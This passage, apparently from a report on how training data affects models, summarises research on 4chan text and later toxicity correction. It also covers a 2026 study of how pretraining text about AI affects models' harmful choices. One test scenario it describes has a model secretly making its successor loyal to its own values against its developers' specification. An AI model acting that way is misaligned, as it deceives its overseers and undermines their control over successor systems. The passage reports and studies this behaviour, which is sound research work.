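They explain their results with a theory of how models store concepts. A model represents each concept as a direction in its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

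Eᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over all other concepts *j*

An entanglement value near 0 means the concept is represented separately from others, and a value near 1 means it almost coincides with another. In a toy model, a pattern that was rare in the training data was more entangled than common ones, and adding examples of it separated it from them. If toxicity is entangled with harmless concepts, a developer who suppresses toxicity also damages those concepts. The researchers did not measure entanglement directly in the larger models, but they found that simple classifiers applied to the models' activations detected toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when 4chan posts made up 25% of the models' training data.

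The table compares models trained on no 4chan text with models trained on 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text, so lower is better for every score. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, and steering shifts its activations away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Training data | Treatment | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
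|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without preference training or steering, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. After preference training, it was much less toxic than the clean model. Steering gave more mixed results. When the two models predicted ordinary text about equally well, the 4chan model did far better on one set of prompts and slightly worse on the other. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made steering less effective. Li and colleagues say the best share has to be found by experiment, and it may differ for larger models.

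Developers who follow the balancing test would have trouble justifying training on 4chan, where users often attack real people. If the finding holds at scale, leaving 4chan out could make a model's toxicity harder to correct later. Toxic text about invented people might also make toxicity easier to correct, without the personal data, but Li and colleagues did not test that.

A model that has rarely seen people discuss their illness or faith, both special categories of data, might handle those subjects clumsily, and fine-tuning might have less to build on. The toxicity results only make this plausible, because toxicity is a way of speaking, whereas health is a subject.

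### Stories about AI and the behaviour of AI

The web contains a lot of text about AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model more likely to choose the same behaviour. Its models had the same size and design as those of O'Brien and colleagues. For one model, the team replaced the 9.3% of pretraining data flagged by a blocklist with repeats of other text. The flagged data covered general discussion of AI as well as unflattering portrayals of intelligent machines. Two other models kept all the natural text and also received invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

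The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model designs its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to its own values. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions below, but not those in the second. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any fine-tuning.

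| Pretraining data | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Fine-tuning narrowed the differences without removing them. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the harmful action 34% of the time on the first group of questions, compared with 9% for the model with the good examples. After fine-tuning, the model with extra bad examples behaved better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues think the bad examples may have made the behaviour easier to train away, much as Li and colleagues found with toxicity.

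The scenarios are simple, and choosing between two written options is not the same as acting. The team could afford only one training run per condition, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. The drop from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be chance.

The filtered model is the most informative about missing sources. Removing the AI text lowered its average on seven ability benchmarks by only one point, from 49% to 48%, while its rate of harmful choices fell by 14 to 18 points. The amount of text removed was similar to the 8% that opt-outs removed from FineWeb-Edu. Missing text can therefore change a model's choices a great deal while barely changing its ability scores. This does not show that opt-outs have the same effect, because Tice and colleagues removed specifically the text that bore on their questions, while opt-outs remove some text on almost every subject. The legal test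 also gives no reason to remove text about AI in general, because such text is not personal data.

A privacy filter is more like this experiment when it targets one subject, such as sexual orientation or mental illness. The results suggest that such a filter could change how a model responds to a user who mentions that subject, possibly for the better if much of the removed text was hostile. Tice and colleagues also found that adding 1% of good examples had a larger effect than removing 9% of the data. A developer who has to delete real patients' stories might therefore limit any damage by adding conversations in which invented patients describe their illness and get a considerate answer.
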